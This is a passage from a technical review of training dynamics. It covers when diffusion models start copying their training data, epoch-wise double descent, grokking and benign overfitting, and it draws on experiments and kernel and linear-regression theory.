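Favero and colleagues found the same linear growth in much larger models. They trained U-Nets with about 0.5 billion parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images for 262,144 steps. By the end, copies made up 1% of samples for the largest training set and 100% for the smaller ones. When training and validation loss began to separate, the network trained on 16,384 images had an FID of 5.4 and none of its samples were copies. Its FID rose with further training. So a network with about 30,000 parameters per training image can still produce good new images if training stops in time.

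In a second experiment, they trained one model on each of two sets of 2,048 CelebA faces that shared no images, then generated images from both models using the same random noise. Before the memorisation time, the two models produced nearly identical faces, so they must have learned something about faces in general rather than about their own examples. After that time, their outputs diverged, and each model's images became more like its own training set.

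The pattern extends to text. In masked diffusion, the noise hides characters and the network learns to fill them in. Favero and colleagues trained a transformer with 165 million parameters on 64 to 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text, each 256 characters long. They measured copying by the share of generated characters that matched the closest training passage. Validation loss fell at first, then jumped when the model began to reproduce training passages with only a few wrong letters. The training time before the jump was again proportional to the number of passages.

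They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model pretrained on a huge dataset, on up to 8,192 captioned images. After 8,192 steps, its outputs resembled their nearest training images about as much as different images in the dataset resembled one another. After 262,144 steps, the similarity had doubled.

### When copying comes before learning is complete

Nobody can write down the rules that faces obey, so it is hard to tell whether a model of faces has finished learning. Favero and colleagues therefore used an artificial grammar with known rules. A hidden symbol expands into a pair of symbols, and each of those expands into another pair, until three rounds of expansion produce a string of eight visible symbols. Each level has 16 possible symbols, and each symbol has four possible expansions. Only 262,144 strings obey the rules, about one in 16,000 of the possible eight-symbol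 strings, so a network is very unlikely to produce a valid string by chance.

Earlier work by the same group found that learning such a grammar takes about $vm^{L+1}$ examples, where $v$ is the number of symbols, $m$ the number of expansions and $L$ the number of levels. Here that is $16 \times 4^4 = 4{,}096$. With 256 or 1,024 training strings, the network's output became valid only when it began to copy its training data. With 16,384, more than 85% of the strings it generated were valid well before copying started.

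The number of steps needed to learn the whole grammar depends on the grammar, while the memorisation time grows with the training set. Below about 4,096 examples, the network starts copying before it has learned all the rules, so no stopping time gives strings that are both valid and new.

Training on too few examples can still teach part of the grammar. In a version with five levels and three expansions per symbol, the formula gives these requirements:

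| Levels of rules learned | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 432 |
| 3 | 1,296 |
| 4 | 3,888 |
| 5 | 11,664 |

A network trained on 1,024 strings learned the lowest levels one after another, but it satisfied the rules of the top two levels only once it was copying training strings. Stopping before then gives strings that are coherent over short stretches but not as a whole.

Two networks trained on separate sets of 1,024 strings also made nearly the same predictions until they began to memorise, even though neither had learned the full grammar. The agreement between the two face models is therefore evidence that they were not copying, but not that they had learned faces completely. Some of the faces they generated were inconsistent, which Favero and colleagues attribute to the same kind of partial learning.

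### Two groups of eigenvalues

To explain the linear growth, Bonnaire and colleagues analyse a network with $p$ random features of a $d$-dimensional input. Training adjusts only the weights that combine these features. At a fixed noise level the problem is linear in those weights, so the spectral filter applies. The time needed to fit a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is proportional to $p/(d\lambda)$.

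The relevant matrix averages the products of features over all noisy versions of the training examples. Each feature has a part that is linear in the input and a part that is not:

1. The linear parts lie in $d$ directions, which all the examples share. Their eigenvalues are of order $p/d$.
2. The nonlinear parts are similar for noisy versions of the same example but nearly unrelated between examples. This adds about one direction per example, and since each example has weight $1/n$ in the average, the eigenvalues are of order $p/n$.
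3. If $p$ is larger than $n+d$, the remaining directions do not affect the training or test loss.

Dividing $p/d$ by these eigenvalues gives the fitting times:

| Directions | Number | Eigenvalue | Fitting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all examples | $d$ | $p/d$ | constant |
| Specific to one example | $n$ | $p/n$ | $n/d$ |

With 100 dimensions, for instance, fitting the example-specific directions takes about 16 times as long as fitting the shared ones when there are 1,600 examples, and about 32 times as long when there are 3,200, ignoring constants. The $1/n$ shrinkage of the weak eigenvalues follows from averaging over the examples in this model, whereas it was an assumption in the earlier 100-direction regression problem.

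The two groups separate clearly only when $p$ is much larger than $n$ and $n$ is much larger than $d$. The theory also assumes an odd activation function, output weights that start at zero, infinitely small steps, an exact average over the added noise, and Gaussian data with no preferred direction. The population score of such data is a multiple of the input, which is far simpler than the score of natural images. The theory predicts when the training and test losses separate, but it does not predict when a sampler produces copies.

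### Fitting a pull towards each example

Favero and colleagues derive the same dependence on $n$ for a broader class of kernels and without Gaussian data. They consider a noise level $\sigma$ much smaller than the distance between training examples, so the noisy training data form $n$ small, separate clouds. Inside the cloud around $x_i$, the empirical score is close to $-(x-x_i)/\sigma^2$, a strong pull towards $x_i$. The population score is smooth at this scale, so memorising $x_i$ means learning that pull.

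To find how quickly a kernel method can learn it, they use a test function they call a scorelet:

$$\phi_i(x) = a^\top (x-x_i) \ \text{ near } x_i, \qquad \phi_i(x) = 0 \ \text{ further than a few } \sigma \text{ away},$$

where $a$ is any unit vector and a smooth cutoff joins the two parts. The kernel depends only on the distance $r$ between two inputs, and at short distances it behaves like $\kappa(0) - Cr^\nu$. The average eigenvalue of the scorelet, weighted by how much of it lies in each eigen-direction, is

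$$\bar\lambda = \frac{\langle \phi_i, T\phi_i\rangle}{\|\phi_i\|^2},$$

where $T$ averages a function over the noisy training data using the kernel. The calculation has three steps.

1. The scorelet is of order $\sigma$ inside its cloud, which holds $1/n$ of the data. The denominator is therefore of order $\sigma^2/n$.
2. The numerator involves pairs of points that both lie in the cloud, which make up $1/n^2$ of all pairs. The constant $\kappa(0)$ cancels because the scorelet is positive on one side of $x_i$ and negative on the other. The next term, $Cr^\nu$, leaves a numerator of order $\sigma^{2+\nu}/n^2$.
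3. Dividing gives $\bar\lambda$ of order $\sigma^\nu/n$, and hence a memorisation time of at least order $n/\sigma^\nu$.

Halving the noise level doubles this time for the tangent kernel of a ReLU network, which has $\nu = 1$, and quadruples it for random-feature kernels, which have $\nu = 2$. The eigenvalues of the directions that carry the population score converge to fixed values as $n$ grows, so the generalisation time stays constant.

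$1/\bar\lambda$ is a lower bound on the time needed for the slowest part of learning a scorelet, so it does not by itself rule out fitting part of the scorelet much earlier. If the target were a single scorelet, convexity would give the stronger result that the unlearned share at time $t$, measured by the overlap of the error with $\phi_i$, is at least $e^{-\bar\lambda t}$. But the real target combines many scorelets with the population score.

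The argument requires a fixed kernel, low noise and well-separated examples. In experiments with one-hidden-layer networks, Favero and colleagues found the predicted dependence on $n$ and $\sigma$ both in the fixed-feature regime and when they initialised the networks so that the features would change.

In both theories, the loss is an average over the training examples. With a summed loss, both times would be $n$ times shorter, but their ratio would still grow in proportion to $n$.

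### Overfitting the loss without copying

A model can overfit its training loss long before it produces copies. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove this for kernel models whose number of training examples is proportional to the dimension $d$ of the data. Training passes through three phases:

| Training time | What the model has learned | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to order $d$ | The main directions in which the data vary | Falling | Falls to its minimum, then rises |
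| A higher power of $d$ | Narrow bumps around each training example, and elsewhere the score of pure noise | Near zero | High |
| Longer than any power of $d$ | The empirical score | Near zero | About twice the amount above its floor |

For the last row, the floor is a loss of zero, which means predicting the added noise perfectly, and the comparison is with the plateau in the middle phase. In that phase the model has lost the correlations between pixels that it learned earlier, but it does not copy training examples. In high dimensions, a typical sampling path never comes close enough to a training example to reach that example's bump. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove this for training times up to just below order $d^{7/6}$, which covers the start of the middle phase.

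In the U-Nets that Bonnaire and colleagues trained, which are practical networks, copying followed overfitting after a much shorter delay than in the kernel models, and both times were proportional to $n$. The kernel models can generate only Gaussian samples, whatever the training data look like, so they cannot produce realistic faces. Because $n$ and $d$ grow together in the kernel theory, times of order $n$ cannot be distinguished from times of order $d$, so the theory does not test whether the window widens with more data.

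The definition of memorisation time matters. Marion and Wu use the time when the training and test losses separate, which can come well before the model first copies a training example. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, likewise find that image models gradually overfit the denoising loss at intermediate noise levels, while errors in the learned score prevent them from reproducing training images exactly.

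A single memorisation time also hides differences between examples. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, a 2026 paper on artificial grammars, relates each example's rarity to the training step at which it first appears in the output. Fragments of training strings became overrepresented before any complete string did. A model can therefore pass a test for complete copies while already reusing a limited set of fragments.

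### Larger models

Marion and Wu tested the linear rule independently on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, with networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters. When they divided training time by the number of images, the curves before memorisation coincided. Larger networks began to memorise sooner but produced better samples beforehand. Higher learning rates also improved the best samples and shortened the time to memorisation by less than the increase in step size would suggest.

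The same experiments show a weakness in using FID to decide when to stop. Marion and Wu found that FID was nearly the same whether they compared the generated images with the training set or the test set, even after copying had begun. A set of copied images can still have roughly the right overall statistics. FID measures image quality, so checking whether the images are new requires a separate test.

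In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) extended the CelebA experiments to networks of up to 240 million parameters. They gave each training image a fixed number of noisy versions and trained for 2 million steps. Without early stopping, the largest networks ended with a higher test loss than smaller ones. When each run was stopped at its lowest test loss, that loss fell steadily as the networks grew, and large networks stopped early beat small ones trained to the end. The FID of the stopped models did not fall steadily, perhaps because the lowest test loss does not always coincide with the best images.

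Their random-feature model suggests why overfitting harms very large diffusion networks, although it is sometimes harmless in regression. The effect depends on $m$, the number of noisy versions of each training image. When $m = 1$, the problem is ordinary regression and the largest models have the lowest test loss, but overfitting already does harm at $m = 2$. Each extra noisy version gives more information about the empirical score around the image, so training's tendency to find smooth solutions leads it towards the function that copies the training images. Real training uses fresh noise on every pass, so $m$ is typically about 2,000, and larger networks fit this copying function more closely.

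### An optimiser that shortens the delay

The linear rule relies on gradient descent being slow in directions with small eigenvalues, and some optimisers speed up those directions. The rule still seems to hold with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. Bonnaire and colleagues found linear growth with Adam on artificial data, although both times came after fewer steps, and Favero and colleagues used Adam in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

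Muon is a newer optimiser that makes each update to a weight matrix nearly equal in size across all of the matrix's directions. In *Controlling Polar Exposure to Delay Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wang and Cai (2026) compared it with gradient flow on a random-feature model with 64 dimensions. Memorisation time grew roughly in proportion to the training set size $n$ under gradient flow, but only as about $n^{0.2}$ under Muon, so doubling the data lengthened Muon's memorisation time by about 15%. With 512 examples, Muon's window was between 21 and 30 times narrower than gradient flow's, depending on the noise level.

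An idealised version of Muon shows the cause. It moves every coefficient towards its target at the same constant speed $\eta$, so the time to memorise depends on how far the coefficients have to travel and not on their eigenvalues. If the example-specific detail has total squared size of order $n$ and is spread evenly over $r$ directions, each coefficient has to travel about $\sqrt{n/r}$, and

$$t_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac nr}.$$

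This grows as $\sqrt n$ if $r$ is fixed, and not at all if $r$ grows in proportion to $n$. Wang and colleagues measured growth of about $n^{0.6}$ in a setting with only 16 dimensions, which limits $r$.

They then trained U-Nets with 6.5 million parameters on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average step at which the FID reached a fixed target and the step at which 5% of samples were copies.

| Training images | Optimiser | Quality target reached | 5% copies |
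|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | SGD | 16,000 | not by 200,000 |
| 2,000 | AdamW | 14,000 | 124,000 |
| 2,000 | Muon | 8,000 | 28,000 |
| 10,000 | SGD | 18,000 | not by 400,000 |
| 10,000 | AdamW | 14,000 | not by 400,000 |
| 10,000 | Muon | 12,000 | 96,000 |

SGD is stochastic gradient descent, and AdamW is a variant of Adam. Muon reached the quality target first but also started copying training images far sooner. Training on five times as many images delayed Muon's copying by a factor of 3.4, which corresponds to growth of about $n^{0.77}$. This exponent is rough because it comes from only two training-set sizes, but the growth is much closer to linear than in the random-feature result. The quality targets, an FID of 88 for the smaller set and 64.9 for the larger one, were also undemanding.

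Wang and colleagues prove that switching optimisers during training can restore the linear delay in an idealised model with fixed features. Suppose training uses Muon until the samples are good, then switches to ordinary momentum, either at once or gradually. If the remaining Muon updates are too few to finish memorising the examples by themselves, the rest of the memorisation depends on momentum, whose speed in the directions needed for memorisation is proportional to $1/n$.

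The practical version reduces Muon's share of each update once the FID target has been met, and reduces it faster if copies begin to appear. With 2,000 training images, it reached the target after 8,000 steps, as Muon did, but took about 174,000 steps for 5% of its samples to be copies, compared with 28,000 for Muon. Switching to momentum all at once led to even less copying but worse images, with an FID of 81.5 after 60,000 steps, compared with 77.8 for the gradual change.

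## When test error falls a second time

In some training runs, test error falls, rises and then falls again. Researchers call this epoch-wise double descent, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Stopping at the first rise gives the model from the first minimum in test error, but training longer sometimes leads to a lower one.

### Image classifiers trained on wrong labels

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs. They first gave a fixed share of the training images random wrong labels, and measured test error on correctly labelled images.

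When 20% of the labels were wrong, the way test error changed during training depended on the network's width. In networks too narrow to fit the training set, test error fell throughout training. In networks that could only just fit it, test error fell and then rose. In the widest networks, it fell, rose until the network had nearly fitted the training labels, and then fell again.

The second descent appeared with three optimisers and three kinds of learning-rate schedule. It also appeared on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and in a 5-layer convolutional network. Where Nakkiran and colleagues looked for it without adding wrong labels, they did not find it. With 10% wrong labels, the final test error could be lower than the first minimum, so they warned that stopping when test error starts to rise may not be the best strategy. (The effect itself is older. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise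 Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) points to an observation by Baldi and Chauvin from 1991.)

"Deep Double Descent" explains the second fall in test error using effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Longer training increases this number. The paper hypothesises that further training can raise test error only while the number is close to the size of the training set, and that it lowers test error otherwise.

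### Two speeds of learning, two valleys

*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) gives a different explanation. Each direction in linear regression has its own best stopping time. If those times are far enough apart, the sum of the directions' U-shaped risk curves can have two minima. Heckel and Yilmaz prove that such a sum closely approximates the risk on new inputs when there are far more examples than features, so epoch-wise double descent does not require overparameterisation.

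For example, suppose there are 100 training examples and the noise variance is 1. Fifty fast directions have $\lambda = 1$ and carry a total signal of 0.5, shared equally. One slow direction has $\lambda = 0.001$ and carries a signal of 0.4. The in-sample excess risk is

$$R(t) = \underbrace{0.5\,e^{-2t} + 0.5\,(1-e^{-t})^2}_{\text{fast}} + \underbrace{0.4\,e^{-0.002t} + 0.01\,(1-e^{-0.001t})^2}_{\text{slow}}.$$

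The last column of the table shows the same problem with a slow signal of only 0.15.

| Time $t$ | Excess risk, slow signal 0.4 | Excess risk, slow signal 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.650 |
| 0.7 | 0.649 | 0.400 |
| 7 | 0.894 | 0.647 |
| 100 | 0.828 | 0.623 |
| 500 | 0.649 | 0.557 |
| 2,000 | 0.515 | 0.510 |
| ∞ | 0.510 | 0.510 |

At the first valley, the model has fitted half of the signal and half of the noise in the fast directions. Fitting the rest adds 0.25 to the risk. Much later, the model learns the slow direction, which lowers the risk by 0.39 in one case and 0.14 in the other. The second valley is deeper only in the first case, where this reduction exceeds the earlier increase from fitting the fast directions.

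The noise level matters in the same way. With a slow signal of 0.4, the first rise in test error disappears when the noise variance is below about 0.06. Between 0.06 and about 1.35, the second valley is deeper than the first, and at higher variances the first is deeper.

### Aligning the valleys with step sizes

Instead of choosing between the valleys, one can make them coincide by giving each direction its own step size. For a target of $T$ steps, Heckel and Yilmaz derive

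$$\eta_i = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\left[1 - \left(\frac{\sigma^2/n}{\lambda_i\beta_i^2+\sigma^2/n}\right)^{1/T}\right].$$

With these step sizes, every direction reaches its ideal filter factor $f^*$ at step $T$. In the example with a slow signal of 0.4, this makes the slow direction's steps about 5,400 times as large relative to the fast ones. The lowest excess risk is then 0.26, about half that of the better valley. The formula depends on the unknown signal and noise, so Heckel and Yilmaz suggest tuning the step sizes by trial.

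In a neural network, a practitioner can adjust the step size of each layer but not of each direction. For a very wide two-layer network, Heckel and Yilmaz prove an upper bound on the risk that again combines U-shaped trade-offs, whose timing depends on the two layers' starting weights and step sizes. In a simulation with noiseless labels, a step size of 0.00008 in both layers produced double descent. Reducing the second layer's step size to 0.000001 removed the double descent and lowered the risk.

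Heckel and Yilmaz then trained a 5-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. The largest singular values of its Jacobian at the start of training belonged mostly to the last layer, so that layer learned much faster than the others. Using a smaller step size for the last layer removed the double descent, and the best early-stopped model had a lower test error than with equal step sizes. In ResNet18, using smaller step sizes for the later half of the layers also removed the double descent. Heckel and Yilmaz have no theory for these two networks, but the results fit their explanation.

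### When the second valley is deeper

*When and how epochwise double descent happens* (Stephenson and Lee, 2021) also starts from differences in learning speed, but emphasises which directions the noise affects. In its linear model, label noise affects only the directions with large eigenvalues, while the slowly learned directions are informative and free of noise. Noise spread evenly over the same random data would not produce a second descent. As in the numerical example, the model has two noise thresholds. Double descent occurs only when the noise exceeds the first, and above the second, test error is lower at its earlier minimum than at its later one.

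Their experiments with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 show the same order. They trained the network with stochastic gradient descent at several widths (the standard is 64) and repeated each setting with ten random seeds.

| Wrong labels | Width 64 | Width 92 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No rise | No rise |
| 2.5% to 5% | Second valley deeper | Second valley deeper |
| 7.5% | Not in the range where the second is deeper | Second valley deeper |
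| 10% | First valley deeper | First valley deeper |

At 2.5%, the first rise was no larger than the random variation in test error. Networks of width 4 and 32 showed little or no double descent at any noise level.

These thresholds depend on the training setup. At 10% noise, the final test error fell below the first minimum in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments but ended above it in Stephenson and Lee's. Nakkiran and colleagues trained their ResNets with Adam, which may partly explain the difference, but neither paper tests this.

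Stephenson and Lee also removed double descent in two ways. First, they reduced the training images to their 100 largest principal components, which hold 90% of the variance. Double descent vanished but test error was higher, which suggests that the discarded detail contained the slow, useful features. Second, they trained the network normally and then replaced the last layer's weights with values from an approximate formula for its fully trained weights. Double descent disappeared at every noise level from 0 to 40%, and test error was lower than with standard training whenever there were wrong labels.

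Both this method and Heckel and Yilmaz's stop the last layer's own learning curve from adding a separate valley to the test error, although Heckel and Yilmaz slow the last layer down instead of finishing its training immediately. Stephenson and Lee regard their result as a counterexample to the effective-complexity hypothesis, because their procedure eventually fits the whole training set without a second descent.

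Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. The largest, with six hidden layers, fitted only the correct labels for the first 100 epochs. It then fitted the wrong ones, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000 before falling again. The two smaller networks eventually fitted the wrong labels equally well but showed no second descent in up to a million epochs, so fitting all the noise is not enough to cause one. In the largest network's later layers, correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class produced increasingly different activations. Test images that the network classified correctly produced activations similar to those of the correctly labelled images, which may explain why memorising wrong labels did little harm to its other predictions.

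Double descent can also occur without deliberately added label noise. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) reports it in the test loss of large networks that sorted simulated particle collisions into four classes. It appeared with 7 million collisions in realistic, unequal class proportions, but not with 800,000 in equal proportions. The paper suggests class imbalance is the cause, though the two datasets also differ in size.

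### Grokking

The delay is more extreme in grokking, where test accuracy stays near chance long after training accuracy becomes almost perfect, and then rises. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered this in *Grokking* (2022), using small transformers that learned to fill in tables of mathematical operations.

One table listed the results of division modulo 97, in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 96. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained on half of the table's 9,312 entries. Its training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect.

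Less data made the delay much longer. When 25% to 30% of the entries in a table of permutations were used for training, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the median time five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, validation accuracy lagged less behind training accuracy.

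Grokking and double descent both involve late improvement, but they differ in other ways:

| | Epoch-wise double descent | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task | Image classification | Small tables with an exact rule |
| Wrong labels | Usually present | None |
| Test accuracy before the late improvement | Good at first, then worse | Near chance |
| Between the two phases | The network fits wrong labels | The network has memorised the training entries but not learned the rule |

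The distinction is less clear for the loss. In the division experiment, validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell, which is a double descent. But accuracy had no useful early peak, so the early model was not worth keeping.

### Why the rule can take so long to appear

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) gave an early explanation of grokking. They plotted training and test loss against the overall size of the weights and found that training loss is low for all large enough weights, while test loss is low only near an intermediate size. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly but generalise only after weight decay has shrunk the weights. By changing the size of the weights, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks.

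Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that a similar delay occurs even in ridge regression with noiseless labels. With more features than examples, the training data give no information about some directions. If the weights start at random values, their components in those directions do not affect training error but do affect predictions on new inputs. Only the penalty removes them. With a penalty of strength $\alpha$, gradient flow shrinks them as

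$$w(t) = e^{-\alpha t}\,w(0).$$

Suppose the true function is zero, every direction present in the training data has eigenvalue 0.1, and $\alpha = 0.0001$. Training error falls to 1% of its starting value by about $t = 23$, while the test error due to the unseen directions takes until about $t = 23{,}000$ to fall to 1% of its own. Halving $\alpha$ doubles the time the test error takes but barely changes the time for the training error. Starting from zero, as in the earlier linear examples, avoids this delay because there is nothing to remove in the unseen directions. In experiments with nonlinear networks, Xu, Vardi and Safran found that the delay depended on the training settings in qualitatively the same way.

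Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because the division run of Power and colleagues grokked without it. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that can also grok without weight decay. In that model, the delay depends on the starting weights, the strength of the signal, regularisation and the ratio of examples to dimensions. Even when the model has almost learned the useful feature, leftover noise can keep test accuracy low.

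For neural networks, Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 that grokking marks a switch from nearly fixed features to feature learning. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues tested a strict version of this idea on modular addition, permutations and a parity task. They measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the classes using the network's internal features. Depending on the task and network, about 5% to 50% of the total improvement in this measure on test data came before test accuracy began to rise. The features were therefore already improving while the last layer was adapting mainly to the training examples.

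Chou and colleagues also re-examined a grokking example on MNIST from *Omnigrok*. That experiment used only 1,000 training images and multiplied the starting weights by more than four. Test accuracy ended at about 80%, and the internal features got worse before they improved. With standard starting weights and more data, the delay disappeared. They conclude that the late rise in test accuracy was recovery from a poor training setup. They found a similar problem in an example of epoch-wise double descent, where the double descent disappeared when they removed the wrong labels.

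These explanations apply to different models and need not conflict. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reviews several of the competing accounts and concludes that no unified explanation exists yet.

### Evidence from a large language model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in ten pretraining checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They grouped training texts by when the model's loss on them became low and stable, and matched each group with similar benchmark questions on mathematics, code, common sense or specialist knowledge. Benchmark accuracy often improved only after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts the model learned later.

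This is weaker evidence than the division experiment. OLMoE saw most of its data only about once, so a low loss on a text need not mean the model had memorised it. The benchmarks test different skills from next-word prediction, and the researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it. They also focused on questions that the model was consistently answering correctly by the end, which made late improvement easier to find. The results show that training loss can level off before useful abilities do, but not that the model went through a long period of overfitting. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that phenomena such as grokking and double descent may have little relevance to practical training.

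### What stopping at the first rise can miss

A rule that stops training at the first rise in error misses any lower minimum that comes later, and that minimum can take a long time to reach. In the two-speed example with the stronger slow signal, the risk takes until about $t = 500$ to fall back to the level of its first minimum, some 700 times as long as it took to reach that minimum. In the largest network of Kubo and colleagues, the rise in test loss lasted thousands of epochs. Patience settings let training continue through a limited number of checks without improvement, but the limit is usually much too low for delays this long.

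Grokking can also cause a rule that allows small rises in test error but halts when progress stalls to stop training too early, because test accuracy may hardly change for most of the run. But when the first minimum in test error is the lower one, training longer uses more computation and produces a worse model. The early part of the test-error curve does not show whether a lower minimum will follow, because that depends on how much useful signal the model has yet to learn.

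## When training to zero error beats stopping

Some models keep improving until they have fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová give an exact condition for this in a family of kernel methods and observed something similar in large, deep image classifiers. The kernel result builds on benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well.

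### How weak directions absorb noise

In the earlier case with 100 training examples and one signal direction, interpolation had an excess risk of 0.5, equal to the noise variance, when tested on the training inputs with fresh labels. The same kind of model can have a much lower excess risk on new inputs.

Suppose each input has one strong feature with variance 1, which carries the signal with a weight of 1, and 10,000 weak features with variance 0.0001 each, which carry no signal. The noise variance is again 0.5. As before, each training example has a combination of weak features that the others barely share, which the model can use to fit that example's noise. The training data again have 99 eigenvalues near 0.01 and one near 1, so training follows nearly the same path.

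A new input also overlaps very little with these combinations. The typical overlap is about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$ of its full size, so each example's noise adds only 0.0001 of its variance to the new prediction. The 100 examples add $0.5 \times 100 \times 0.0001 = 0.005$ to the excess risk, and noise in the strong direction adds another 0.005. At interpolation, the excess risk on new inputs is therefore about 0.01 instead of 0.5.

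Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, prove a general version. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the eigenvalues of the input distribution, and let $s_k$ be the sum of all of them after the first $k$. The theorem uses two effective ranks:

$$r_k = \frac{s_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{s_k^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\cdots}.$$

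If the directions after the first $k$ all have equal eigenvalues, both ranks equal the number of those directions. Otherwise both are smaller. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a certain constant times $n$. When $k^*$ is small compared with $n$, the excess risk due to noise is within constant factors of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

In the example, $k^* = 1$ and $R_1 = 10{,}000$, so each term in the brackets is 0.01, which matches the direct calculation. For the model to learn the signal, the sum of all the eigenvalues must also be small compared with $n\lambda_1$. Otherwise the weak features absorb part of the signal too.

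These conditions are restrictive if the input distribution is fixed and has infinitely many directions. No power law $k^{-a}$ with $a > 1$ satisfies them, and eigenvalues of the form $k^{-1}\ln^{-b}(k+1)$ satisfy them only if $b > 1$. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve when the dimension is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, because a little extra variance spread evenly over all the directions can be enough. The number of parameters alone does not determine whether overfitting is benign. If there are as many equally strong directions as examples, the excess risk stays above a constant multiple of the noise variance.

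The theorem describes the interpolating solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to solutions that minimise other measures of the weights' size. Bartlett and colleagues caution that their theorem does not apply directly to wide neural networks, whose tangent features are not independent after rescaling.

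### Low final error and the best stopping time

Overfitting can be benign even when stopping earlier would have given a better model. In the example with 10,000 weak features, the excess risk on new inputs is lowest at about $t = 7.5$, when it is 0.005. Training to the end doubles it to 0.01. With a million weak features and the same total variance, the weak features would add only 0.00005 to the excess risk, and stopping early would reduce it by about 1%.

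*Memorize to Generalize* (Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi, 2022) shows that in linear regression with more features than examples, a good model sometimes has to fit its training data very closely. As the noise variance $\sigma^2$ becomes small, any method whose training error is at least a constant times $\sigma^4$ has a higher test error than necessary. If $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, then, ignoring the constant, the best model's training error must be below $\sigma^4 = 0.0001$, a hundredth of the noise variance. The discrepancy principle, which stops when the training error reaches $\sigma^2$, would stop far too early.

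Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) conclude in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* that, for random features regression on a large class of problems with power-law spectra, test error is close to its minimum only if training error is much smaller than test error. Noise still matters. In the model of *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019), the best ridge penalty shrinks to zero when the signal is strong enough relative to the noise. Advani and Saxe found a similar pattern in neural networks. With fairly clean labels, early stopping gave their larger networks almost no benefit, and their largest, with 16,326 hidden units, generalised best of all without it.

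In these cases the noise is small. The experiment of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová is more surprising because a fifth of the labels are random.

### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained image classifiers on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images: 2,800 cats labelled $+1$, 2,800 dogs labelled $-1$, and 1,400 automobiles, each with a fixed random label of $+1$ or $-1$. Test error is the share of 2,000 new cat and dog images that the model misclassifies. Memorisation error is the share of training automobiles whose random label the model gets wrong, so it starts near 50% and reaches zero once the model has memorised them all.

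The experiment compared a convolutional network with fixed random features, trained only in its last layer, with fully trained networks of different depths. The fully trained networks were convolutional networks with two, four and six layers and two residual networks, which have shortcut connections that skip some layers. Network widths were set to give about 1, 10 or 100 trained parameters per image, or roughly 7,000, 70,000 and 700,000 in total. The fully trained networks were trained for 1,500 passes through the data with the squared loss, a constant learning rate and no weight decay.

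In the fixed-feature model and the smaller or shallower networks, test error fell and then rose as the models memorised the automobiles. In the larger, deeper networks, test error reached its lowest point only after memorisation error had fallen to zero, and it rose little or not at all afterwards. Each curve averages about 30 runs that share one training set but differ in starting weights and image order. The results are plotted without a table of values, so the contrast between architectures is clearer than the exact size of any remaining gap.

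A network can also reach zero memorisation error without interpolating under the squared loss. For example, a score of 0.2 for an automobile labelled 1 classifies it correctly but does not fit the label exactly. After 1,500 passes, the training loss was still positive and slowly falling. The fixed-feature model also trained for up to $10^{12}$ steps, compared with 82,500 for the others, so the deep networks might still deteriorate with longer training.

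### Changing the training procedure

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová repeated the experiment with a procedure closer to normal practice, using cross-entropy (the logistic loss), randomly cropped and flipped images, and a learning rate that rose and then decayed. They trained five architectures with about 2.7 million parameters each on 6,144 images, using 2,000 passes for most of the architectures. All five reached zero memorisation error, and their test error then stayed roughly constant.

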